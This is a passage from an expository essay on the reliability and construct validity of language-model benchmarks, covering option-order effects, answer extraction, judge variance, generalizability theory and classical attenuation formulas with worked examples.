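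Bias toward certain letters explains only part of why shuffling the options changes a model's answers. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested models on 20-option questions where they gave most options almost no chance of being right. Shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Moving only the implausible options, while every plausible option kept its place and letter, still changed 15.3%. The figures for Gemma 4 12B were 11.0% and 6.0%.

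The size of the effect varies widely even among similar models. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) covers eight open models that process video and sound. On questions with misleading content, shuffling changed the accuracy of five of them by 2 points or less but lowered Qwen3-Omni's by 11.2 points. Some strong models may also look stable because the test is easy for them, since a model that gets 98% right has little room to show a bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba in which position bias was detectable only for models that got roughly 60% to 95% of the questions right.

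The punctuation around the answer options can also affect scores. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) asked seven models questions about images, with the options presented in 48 formats. These differed only in the labels (A, a, 1 or I), the mark next to each label, and the separator between options. The researchers cancelled out the effect of option order and turned off random sampling, so rerunning the same format should have given the same scores.

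In the worst case, a change of format moved LLaVA-OV from second-last to first on one benchmark and shifted its accuracy by nearly 50 points. Newer models varied less. Two small versions of GPT-5.2 moved by about 4 points each on another benchmark. Rosenthal and colleagues trace part of the instability to tokens, the chunks a model divides text into. Some models read "(A" as a single token, so the bare letter they must reply with never appears in the question as a separate token.

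This is the best evidence here against a strong form of premise 2. These tests had constrained answers, a fixed scoring rule and no randomness, but the rankings still depended on commas and brackets. However, the results concern questions about images, and the largest swings come from older open models.

### Finding the answer in the reply

Before software can mark a reply, it has to find the answer in it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolates this step by applying three extraction rules to the same replies, which Qwen3-8B produced in a single run through the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

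The loose rule was evidently bad, and a careful evaluator would have noticed. But the other two rules are both reasonable, and the scores they produce differ by 2.5 points, about three times the standard error.

Extracting the answer letter from a multiple-choice reply can be as hard as extracting the number from a GSM8K reply. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows one extraction rule picking up an answer from the middle of a model's reasoning, and another missing the final answer because of unexpected formatting. The procedure in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* runs each multiple-choice reply through a series of text patterns and then uses a language model to extract the letter. Designers often choose multiple choice to avoid using a language model as a scorer, but this procedure still uses one in a smaller role.

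### Changing the scoring scheme

Most multiple-choice benchmarks still use Kelly's system of one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares this with six schemes from educational testing. In one, the model loses points for wrong answers and may abstain. In another, it crosses out options as wrong. The table shows how closely each scheme's ranking of 31 models matched the standard ranking on 1,000 questions from ARC, a school science test.

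| Change to the test | Rank correlation with the standard version |
|---|---|
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.98 |
| Shuffled options | 0.96 |
| Points that depend on stated confidence | 0.95 |
| Penalties for wrong answers, with abstention | 0.94 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.93 |
| A probability for every option | 0.86 |
| Repeated attempts until correct | 0.86 |
| Striking out wrong options | 0.80 |

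Rewording the instructions changed the ranking more than shuffling the options did. The changes in rank overstate the effect, because many of the models had nearly equal scores. GPT-OSS-120B fell from tenth to nineteenth after the rewording, although its score only dropped from 96.8% to 96.0%. Each figure also comes from a single run, so some of the movement is noise.

The three lowest correlations are harder to interpret. *Check The Scoreboard* presents them as a strength, since ruling out wrong options and correcting oneself are different skills from picking the right option. If so, the new ranking reflects a different construct and the old one was not unreliable. But part of the change seems to come from trouble with the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.5% under the standard scheme and zero when it had to give probabilities, and a model that knows most of the answers should not score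 zero. Its score also fell to 76.8% when only the wording of the standard instructions changed.

### Generalizability theory

All these sources of variation act at once, so a separate coefficient for each can be confusing. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 to deal with them together. It works in three steps.

The evaluator first has every model answer every question and every scorer mark every answer. Analysis of variance then splits the variance of the scores into components. One component is the variance between models, which the benchmark is meant to measure. The model-by-question variance is high if, for example, one model does better on heart drugs and another on antibiotics. The model-by-scorer variance is high if, for example, one pharmacist likes long notes and another likes short ones. The remaining variance is the residual.

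Some questions are hard for every model, and some scorers are strict with every model. This doesn't affect a comparison between models that share the same questions and scorers, but it matters if a model has to reach a fixed mark, such as 80% before release, because a stricter scorer could fail a model that another would pass.

The second step is to calculate the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in the final scores that comes from real differences between models. Let *M* be the variance between models, *MQ* the variance of model by question, *MS* the variance of model by scorer and *E* the residual. With *q* questions and *s* scorers,

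*G* = *M* / (*M* + *MQ*/*q* + *MS*/*s* + *E*/(*qs*))

The divisions reflect averaging. The more questions there are, the less it matters that a model is good at a few of them.

The last step, the design study, uses the formula with different numbers of questions and scorers to predict how stable the scores from a different test would be. Suppose the variances are 0.10 for the model, 0.60 for model by question, 0.05 for model by scorer and 0.30 for the residual.

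| Questions | Scorers | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.020 + 0.050 + 0.010 = 0.080 | 0.56 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.002 + 0.050 + 0.001 = 0.053 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.050 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.020 + 0.025 + 0.005 = 0.050 | 0.67 |

Adding one scorer achieves as much as adding an unlimited number of questions, because the model-by-scorer component (*MS*) is divided only by the number of scorers, so adding questions cannot reduce it. A designer who looked only at the size of the components would probably have got this wrong, since the model-by-question component is twelve times as large as *MS*.

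The coefficient also depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. If only one scorer will mark the test, the evaluator can treat that scorer as fixed and count the model-by-scorer variance as a real difference between models. With 30 questions, the coefficient then rises from 0.56 to 0.15 / 0.18, or 0.83, without any change in the data. Exact match is a fixed scorer of this kind. If its extraction rule misreads one model's usual way of stating an answer, that model loses points on every run, and the loss counts as lower ability in the coefficient.

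The coefficient also depends on which models are tested. If the models were more alike, with a variance of 0.02 instead of 0.10, the coefficient for 30 questions and one scorer would drop from 0.56 to 0.20. The smallest gap between two models that the test could reliably detect would stay at 1.96 × √(2 × 0.08), or 0.78 points on the scorers' scale. This gap is often more useful than the coefficient, because people mostly want to compare models with similar scores.

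### Anand's study of benchmarks with language-model judges

Anand applied this theory to benchmarks in which language models score free responses. The study is a single-author preprint from September 2026, and Anand offers the data on request. The algebra is standard, but the estimates need replication.

Anand tested 42 systems, made by combining each of 14 models with three prompt set-ups. These systems responded to open-ended requests from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. A similar group of systems responded to a fourth set of requests, which Anand had picked because they separated systems well. Nine judges scored the responses from 0 to 5, three times each, making about 350,000 judgements in total.

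With a single judge, the coefficient cannot exceed *M* / (*M* + *MS*), however many questions the benchmark has. In the worked example, this ceiling is 0.67. The table gives Anand's estimates and the number of judges a 30-question benchmark needs to reach a coefficient of 0.8, a common threshold for good reliability.

| Question set | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
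|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

The ceiling depends heavily on which judges the evaluator includes. To study disagreement, Anand included a weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of another judge, from a different provider, in the panel of nine. Anand treats the six current models as the main panel. With that panel, the ceiling falls below 0.8 only on MT-Bench, by 0.002, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87. Anand's statement that a single current judge cannot reach 0.8 on MT-Bench is therefore more certain than the estimate supports.

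Better instructions helped as much as better judges. Anand had used the same general scoring guide for every benchmark. On matched material from MT-Bench, switching to the benchmark's own guide, its ten-point scale and its reference answers for some questions raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. The number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. (That this figure equals the one for six judges is a coincidence.)

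The largest improvement came from having four judges choose the better of two responses, one from the system under test and one from a fixed baseline model, instead of giving a score. The ceiling rose to 0.986, so a single judge was enough. This estimate comes from only 11 systems, but the bottom of its interval, 0.934, is still above the ceilings for scores. The range of systems was wide, which inflates such coefficients, but the ceiling stayed above 0.95 when Anand dropped the models from 2023.

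Pairwise comparison restricts the judge's answer but not the tested model's response. Like multiple choice, it is sensitive to the order of the options. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its response first, and the advantage reached 25 points for one system. The median gain in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points, so an evaluator who always showed the new model first could report a typical gain even if the model were no better. Showing each pair in both orders balances out this advantage.

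Small gains can go undetected even when the coefficient is near 1. With one judge and 500 questions, each judged in both orders, two systems had to differ by about 10 points for the gap to be detectable. On the scoring version of MT-Bench with 30 questions, the detectable gap was 0.63 points out of 5, and all 17 published improvements that Anand could compare with it were smaller. That threshold comes from the panel with the weak judges, so it is probably too high for a panel of good modern judges.

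Anand found that more runs of the same judge added little, and that one run per judge was best at every budget examined. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly reports that the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance and that repeated runs mattered much less. These findings are consistent with Wang's advice to average runs, because Wang was concerned with a tested model answering again, whereas these runs repeat a judge's scoring of the same response.

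Human scorers also have a ceiling. On an older set of machine-written summaries, the system-by-scorer variance was 0.34 times the variance between systems for experts, and 0.07 to 0.13 times for language models. By the formula above, the ceiling is about 0.75 for a single expert and about 0.9 for a single model. Anand concedes that this task probably makes the models look better than they are. Consistent judges can also share a bias. On the same summaries, adding questions and judges raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959, but raised the rank correlation with expert opinion only from 0.596 to 0.710.

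### Essays and hands-on tests

Psychologists have long used generalizability theory on human tests, including tests in which people write at length or do a job while examiners watch. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied it to writing by 30 American college students of Chinese. Each student wrote two stories from pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained people and seven language models scored the writing from 0 to 6.

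With two raters and two tasks of each type, the coefficient was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the models. The models differed less than the humans in overall strictness, but they agreed less about which students were better. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may do better. Both coefficients are uncertain because the sample had 30 students.

The choice of task mattered at least as much as the choice of rater. When two people scored the same email reply, their marks had an estimated correlation of 0.85, the kind of figure studies usually report as inter-rater reliability. When one rater's score on one email was used to predict how the student would do on a different email with a different rater, the coefficient fell to 0.54. For the language models, it fell from 0.65 to 0.29. In the people's scores for emails, the student-by-task variance was more than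 five times the student-by-rater variance. For the stories, it was only about one and a half times as large, so the raters' share isn't always negligible.

The US military's tests are the clearest example of free performance scored with almost no scorer error. In a Navy study described by the National Research Council, two examiners watched 26 machinist's mates do 11 tasks in a ship's engine room, such as reading gauges and operating equipment. The correlation between the examiners' total scores was about 0.99. Differences between examiners, in strictness or in how they treated particular sailors or tasks, accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance in the scores. About 60% came from the interaction between sailor and task, because sailors who did well on one task often did badly on another.

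The Marine Corps found the same pattern when it tested 150 infantrymen at two camps. Its 35-task test had a reliability coefficient of about 0.8, and differences between examiners again accounted for almost none of the variation in scores.

Some observers suspected that the examiners had adjusted their marks to match each other's. The National Research Council accepts that this probably happened now and then in the cramped engine room, but it attributes the examiners' agreement more to the design of the tests. The Navy divided each task into 12 to 49 steps in a set order, and trained examiners only had to record whether the sailor had done each step correctly. Their answers were therefore as constrained as those on a multiple-choice test, even though the sailors were doing real work.

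These results weaken the link between free performance and unstable scores. With one examiner and one task, the Navy's coefficient was 0.19. Using eleven tasks and two examiners raised it to 0.72, almost entirely because of the extra tasks. Reaching 0.80 would have required 18 tasks, but a single task in the military's tests could take half an hour, and most of those involved considered longer tests impractical.

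## Construct validity and how it is tested

Testing premise 3, that constrained formats capture less of the construct than free responses do, requires evidence about what the scores measure as well as how stable they are. If being watched by two examiners had made some sailors more nervous than others in the Navy's engine-room test, adding tasks would have made their scores more stable, but the scores would still have reflected nerves as well as skill.

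### Validity of an interpretation

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association considered what publishers should investigate before releasing a psychological test. Testers usually checked a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, an outcome measured separately. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that for many psychological qualities no criterion is good enough. In one example, a psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. But the psychiatrist may have rated a patient as rigid because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk, which may be no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots.

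Cronbach and Meehl proposed treating the meaning of a score as a hypothesis. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but a psychologist who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. If the scores also rise with friends' ratings of tenseness but are unrelated to career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs.

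The same reasoning applies to the multiple-choice warfarin question, which a model might get right through word association alone. Replacing the original antibiotic with rifampicin tests this explanation, because rifampicin speeds up the body's breakdown of warfarin and makes a clot the main danger. A model that relies on the association will still choose bleeding.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, concluded that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. Earlier writers had treated expert review of content and correlation with a criterion as separate kinds of validity, but he treated them as two kinds of evidence for that meaning. He also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence, which some specialists thought made the concept of validity too broad. If he is right, multiple choice is neither valid nor invalid in general.

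### The two threats

Messick names two threats to construct validity. One is construct under-representation, where the test leaves out part of the construct. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Irrelevant features can make a test too hard, as when a model produces the right answer in the wrong data format for the scoring software. They can also make it too easy, as when the wording of the options reveals the answer or the questions were in the model's training data.

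Messick describes irrelevant variance as *reliable* variance. A model that picks up clues from the answer options will probably do so on every run, so its score will be consistently inflated. Some of the apparent stability of constrained formats could come from this effect.

Multiple choice can cause both problems, because it removes the need to produce an answer and rewards eliminating wrong ones. Suppose one model can name the danger unaided for 60% of drug pairs and guesses at random among four options for the rest. It will score 60% + 40% × 0.25, or 70%. A second model can name only 40% of the dangers, but on every other question it can rule out two wrong options. It will score 40% + 60% × 0.5, or 70%. The scores are equal despite a 20-point gap in the ability to produce an answer, because the second model is better at eliminating wrong options.

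Whether elimination is irrelevant depends on the construct. A doctor choosing among four drugs needs to rule some out. Similarly, Messick notes that skill in communicating ideas may contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but be part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Free responses have the same problem, since a fluent writer may get a better mark for the warfarin note than an equally knowledgeable but clumsy one.

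### Expert review of content

The easiest check is to have experts compare the questions with the construct. A pharmacist reading a hundred warfarin-style questions might notice that every one names both drugs, although patients often forget to mention one. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score may therefore be weak evidence of how well it handles problems with large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

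Experts can find such gaps before anyone runs a model. But they judge what a question seems to require, and a model may answer it in another way. A pharmacist who solves the warfarin question by thinking about metabolism may not notice that word association also works. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take the test, because a low mathematics score should be interpreted differently if the errors come from misreading the questions. The nearest equivalent for a benchmark is analyzing the models' errors.

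### Correlations across formats and constructs

If two tests measure the same construct, models that do well on one should do well on the other. This correlation is convergent evidence, and lower correlations with tests of other constructs are discriminant evidence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, combined the two in a table that covers at least two constructs, each measured by at least two methods. They saw reliability and validity as regions on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same construct by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible.

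The data in the table below are invented. Many models take tests of drug interactions and tax law, each in a multiple-choice version and a written-advice version. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations.

| | Drugs, choice | Tax, choice | Drugs, written | Tax, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, choice | (0.95) | | | |
| Tax, choice | 0.80 | (0.94) | | |
| Drugs, written | 0.55 | 0.40 | (0.75) | |
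| Tax, written | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.60 | (0.72) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The first is that correlations between two formats of the same subject, here 0.55 and 0.52, should be well above zero. The second is that they should exceed the correlations between tests that share neither subject nor format, here 0.40 and 0.38. These tests meet both requirements. They fail the third, which is that the same-subject correlations should also exceed those between different subjects in the same format, here 0.80 and 0.60. A model's score on multiple-choice tax questions would predict its multiple-choice drug score better than its score for written drug advice would. The fourth is that the correlations between subjects should follow the same pattern in every format, which takes at least three subjects to check.

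Comparing 0.80 with 0.55 overstates the influence of format, because written answers are scored less reliably, and less reliable scores correlate less with any other measure. Campbell and Fiske's test for the influence of method assumes that all measures are about equally reliable.

Real tables have often looked worse than this one. Campbell and Fiske reprint data on schoolchildren that Kelley (not the Kelly of the reading test) and Krey published in 1934. Classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings alone would have suggested that polite children tend to be honest, but the classmates may have given high marks to children they liked.

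Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If it correlates at 0.40 with an arithmetic test, at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance is irrelevant. If it correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then perhaps 36% or more is relevant. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than simply calling the test valid.

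A low correlation between two tests of the same construct doesn't show which test is flawed. For example, a multiple-choice test could be shallow, or a written test could reward style. Cronbach and Meehl add that the construct itself may be badly formulated, so that the two tests have no single thing to measure.

Two 2026 papers apply these ideas to language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that a model that scores above average on one mathematics benchmark should also do so on another, but that this alone doesn't show a distinct mathematical ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* covers 56 benchmarks, each assigned to a concept. It ranks the models on every benchmark and compares the average rank correlation between benchmarks of the same concept with the average between benchmarks of different concepts. It also checks whether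 benchmarks of different concepts correlate more than expected when they share a method, the comparison that matters most for response formats.

### Prediction of a criterion

A benchmark of medical advice would be more convincing if its scores predicted how well models advised real patients. Such predictive accuracy is the most direct evidence for anyone choosing a model, though its value depends on how well the quality of the advice to patients is measured.

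In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of American primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They compared the models' ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year, adjusted for the pupils' earlier results. Models that agreed better with the observers were no better at identifying the classes that learned more, and many did worse, so an evaluator with only the observers' ratings could easily have chosen the wrong model.

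Hardy and Kim acknowledge that the estimates of learning are noisy and cover a teacher's whole year, while the model receives only part of one lesson. They also found that some smaller or older models tracked learning slightly better than others did, apparently because they did not follow the rating instructions and responded instead to superficial features of the transcripts that happened to correlate with higher gains. A score can therefore predict a criterion without measuring the intended construct, and such a prediction may fail in another school district.

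### Withholding the question and changing the answer

Correlations require scores from many models, but an evaluator can experiment on the test itself with only one, for example by removing the question, leaving the answer options, and checking whether the model still does better than chance. Selch and colleagues did something similar when they withheld the scientific papers.

A score above chance on the options alone shows that clues in the options can help, but not that the model relies on them when it has the question. It may guess from the options only when it can't use the question. A score at chance rules out clues in the options alone, but it doesn't prove validity, because a model could still match words in the question with words in an option. The warfarin question allows this because it contains the word "warfarin".

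An evaluator can test the scoring of free responses by editing an answer and checking whether the mark changes as it should. Delaying the blood test in the warfarin note from day three to day fourteen should lower the mark. Replacing "bleeding" with "haemorrhage" or adding a paragraph of polite filler should not change it. These edits don't test the task itself, so a scorer could pass all of them on notes that respond to an unrealistically easy request.

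Cronbach and Meehl describe a related experiment with coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their schoolwork, the gain supports the test's validity. If it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Language model developers accidentally run a similar experiment whenever training data contains benchmark questions or close copies. Bean and colleagues note that models scored significantly lower on newly written problems similar to those in GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, probably because they had been trained on the originals.

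### Factor analysis across models

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. Evaluators can apply the method to scores on whole benchmarks or on the individual questions within one benchmark.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from bAbI, an early set of reasoning tests. One part of bAbI is supposed to measure basic deduction. A typical item states which animals are afraid of which, adds that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. If the items measured only deduction, the correct answer shouldn't affect which items group together. But an analysis of about 1,000 items found three clusters that almost exactly matched the answers. One contained all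 the items with the answer "sheep", another nearly all those with "wolf", and the third nearly all those with "mouse" or "cat". The scores evidently depended in part on which animals each model tended to name.

Researchers have to interpret the factors in order to name them. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the same researchers extracted four factors from the results of 72 models. GPT-5 suggested a label for each factor based on the 100 items with the largest loadings, and the researchers revised the labels by hand. They labelled one factor "formal, quantitative, multi-step modeling". To check the labels, they correlated scores on those items with scores on two outside benchmarks in science and mathematics. The results broadly fitted the labels, but the researchers call this evidence descriptive and not definitive. That caution seems right, because a language model proposed the labels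 after seeing the items.

### Few models and one general ability

These correlational methods come from psychology, where a study can test thousands of people, but the multitrait-multimethod table in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) covers 25 models. For a correlation of 0.50, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.75 with 25 models and from −0.19 to 0.86 with 10. A sample of 25 models would be too small to reliably distinguish 0.55 from 0.40 in the invented table above.

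Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the models were independent. Many models are versions of one another, and competing developers train on much of the same text. Patterns in the scores can therefore reflect which company made a model instead of what the model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis by Burnham in which the second most important dimension of benchmark scores was "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. This profile is common among Anthropic's Claude models. Someone who expected to find a coding factor could have mistaken this dimension for it.

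Evaluators can test for this by leaving out each developer's models in turn and repeating the analysis. The researchers who studied bAbI did so for MMLU-Pro with 122 models, and their estimates of how hard each item was and how well it separated strong from weak models stayed fairly stable. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which reports a general creativity factor, repeated its analysis on 500 random subsets, each with 60 of its 83 models, and found the same factor. This is a weaker check because a random subset of that size will usually include some models from every large family.

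The other difficulty is that better models tend to be better at almost everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' results on 10 well-known benchmarks. Convergent evidence is therefore almost worthless by itself, since a test of tax law will correlate with a test of drug interactions whether or not either measures what it is meant to. *AGC-Bench* needed a separate check that its factor, which explained 81.5% of the variance, was not just general capability.

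Discriminant evidence also becomes hard to get. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends checking that reasoning scores are uncorrelated with distinct capabilities such as social intelligence. Few benchmarks, even good ones, could pass that test across a wide range of models. Campbell and Fiske's requirement that some correlations be higher than others is more realistic.

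Even those differences become small when the models vary widely in general ability. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability, skill in the subject and skill with the format, and that the last two each have a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 9, tests of one subject in two formats will correlate at 10/11, or 0.91, and tests that share neither subject nor format will correlate at 9/11, or 0.82. If general ability has a variance of only 1, the two correlations are 0.67 and 0.33, which makes the subject's contribution much easier to see. Evaluators should therefore compare models of similar general ability, although this leaves fewer models and so widens the intervals again.

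Different ways of testing validity can also produce conflicting results for the same benchmark. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found such a conflict between structural and predictive tests of a set of economic benchmarks. For questions about format, experiments that change the test are often more informative than correlations, because they compare the same model's performance on different versions.

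### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers offer evidence of validity. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that did not fit the criteria, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 of those. The table shows how many of the 445 used each response format and scoring method.

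| | At least in part | Exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| **Response format** | | |
| Free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| Short answer of a few words | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Structured output, such as JSON | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| **Scoring** | | |
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit against a correct answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Language model as judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
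| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Free responses were more common than multiple choice, although exact match was by far the most common scoring method. At most 30.1% of benchmarks used human ratings or a language-model judge, so at least 16% must have asked for free responses without using either. Designers can do this when a rule can check the result, for instance by running a program the model wrote.

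Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, but the reviewers accepted modest evidence, including a designer's suggestion that the benchmark captured users' intentions better. The review also reports that 31.2% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, but its codebook shows that the reviewers already considered most of these benchmarks realistic. Only 23 papers compared benchmark results with those from a more realistic setting, which is the evidence most needed to support premise 3.

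The review has a reliability problem of its own. Two reviewers read each paper in a random sample of 46, and their average agreement over 30 questions was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which assumes that each answer is equally likely by chance. For a yes-or-no question, that is equivalent to about 76% agreement. The reviewers chose from fixed lists of answers but still did not agree closely on questions that called for judgement. The errors may partly cancel in the totals, but a figure such as 53.4% is less exact than it looks. The review also stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

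### Realism and coverage

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A natural remedy is to make tests more lifelike, as advocates of "authentic" assessment in American schools proposed around 1990. In *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment*, Linn, Baker and Dunbar warned that people too often assume a test is more valid because it involves a real performance. They described a New York geometry teacher whose pupils did outstandingly well in the state exam, which asked for full proofs. He had made them memorise the twelve proofs that might come up, so the exam measured their memory even though it required long, open answers.

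Lifelike tests can also include only a few tasks, which causes problems in schools as it does in the military. Linn and colleagues cite a study by Shavelson, Baxter and Pine in which pupils' results depended heavily on which science experiment they did, such as finding out which paper towel absorbs most or how sowbugs respond to light. A test with two or three such tasks can therefore represent science badly even if every task is realistic.

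Messick noted that people often describe this conflict between depth and breadth as a trade-off between validity and reliability, but he preferred to call it a trade-off between describing one complex task well and supporting broad claims about the construct. His description fits the warfarin case better. A conversation with one simulated patient can show in detail how a model handles one drug pair, while a hundred multiple-choice questions can cover a hundred pairs. If the claim is that a model gives safe advice about medicines in general, both tests under-represent the construct, and making the conversation more realistic would not show how the model handles the other ninety-nine pairs.

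## How reliability and validity limit each other

A hundred multiple-choice questions usually give more consistent scores than a few simulated patients, but the simulated patients are closer to what a medical benchmark is meant to measure. A designer choosing between them needs to know how much a loss of reliability reduces validity. Classical test theory gives an exact answer if validity means the correlation between scores and the construct.

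### The attenuation formula

The theory treats every observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and an error *E*, or *X* = *T* + *E*. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define *T* as the average score that a test taker would get over endless repetitions of the test. *E* is the gap between one observed score and that average. They warn against reading *T* as the real amount of the construct. Points that a model gains from clues in the answer options, for example, belong to *T*.

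Reliability, *r*, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, or var(*T*) / var(*X*). Let *C* be the construct. The error is random and so has no correlation with *C*, which means that the covariance of *X* with *C* is the same as that of *T* with *C*. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

corr(*X*, *C*) = cov(*T*, *C*) / (σ*X* σ*C*) = corr(*T*, *C*) × σ*T* / σ*X* = corr(*T*, *C*) × √*r*

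A score's correlation with the construct equals the correlation between its error-free part and the construct, multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability. Measurement error therefore weakens the correlation, an effect psychologists call attenuation.

No correlation can exceed 1, so a test's validity, measured as its correlation with the construct, cannot exceed √*r*, where *r* is its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49 can therefore have a validity of at most 0.70. A highly reliable test can still have low validity, because its scores might correlate only weakly with the construct even without measurement error.

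Suppose test A consists of multiple-choice questions on drug interactions and test B requires written advice. The construct is the ability to give safe advice. A has a reliability of 0.95 and an error-free correlation of 0.60 with the construct, so its validity is 0.60 × √0.95, or 0.58. B has a reliability of 0.70 but an error-free correlation of 0.85, so its validity is 0.71. B is the better measure although 30% of the variance in its scores is error. It would remain the better measure until its reliability fell below 0.47, which is well under the usual threshold of 0.8.

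Both inputs depend on what counts as a repetition. If B's repetitions used the same questions and the same scorer, its reliability might be 0.95. The scores wouldn't change, so its validity would still be 0.71 and its error-free correlation would be 0.73. The effect of which questions happened to be on the test would now count as part of *T* instead of *E*. An evaluator who took the 0.95 from one study and the 0.85 from another would calculate B's validity as 0.83 instead of 0.71.

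Lee and Harris describe a similar mistake. An investigator wants to know whether candidates would keep their rank order with different questions on a different day, but reports coefficient alpha. Alpha measures how consistent the questions are within a single sitting. It ignores differences between days, so it probably overstates the reliability the investigator cares about.

Used in reverse, the formula divides the correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities to estimate how closely their true scores correlate. In the invented table of drug and tax tests, this raises the correlation between the two drug tests from 0.55 to 0.65, and between the two multiple-choice tests from 0.80 to 0.85. Unreliable marking of the written answers explains some of the gap between these correlations, but format still matters more than subject. Nicewander adapts the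 correction to remove only part of the error, which suits a designer who can improve the scoring but can't perfect it.

### What the same budget buys

Adding questions makes a test more reliable because errors on different questions partly cancel out. If a test becomes *k* times as long, the variance of the average true score stays the same and the error variance falls to 1/*k* of what it was. The new reliability is

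*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. It assumes that the new questions are comparable to the old ones.

| Test | Reliability | Error-free correlation | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| B with twice as many questions | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| B with a tenth as many questions | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

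Doubling B's length raises its validity to 0.77, while A's validity cannot exceed 0.60 at any length. But written advice costs more to score. If each of B's questions costs ten times as much as one of A's and the budget is fixed, B can have only a tenth as many questions as A. Its validity then falls to 0.37, below A's.

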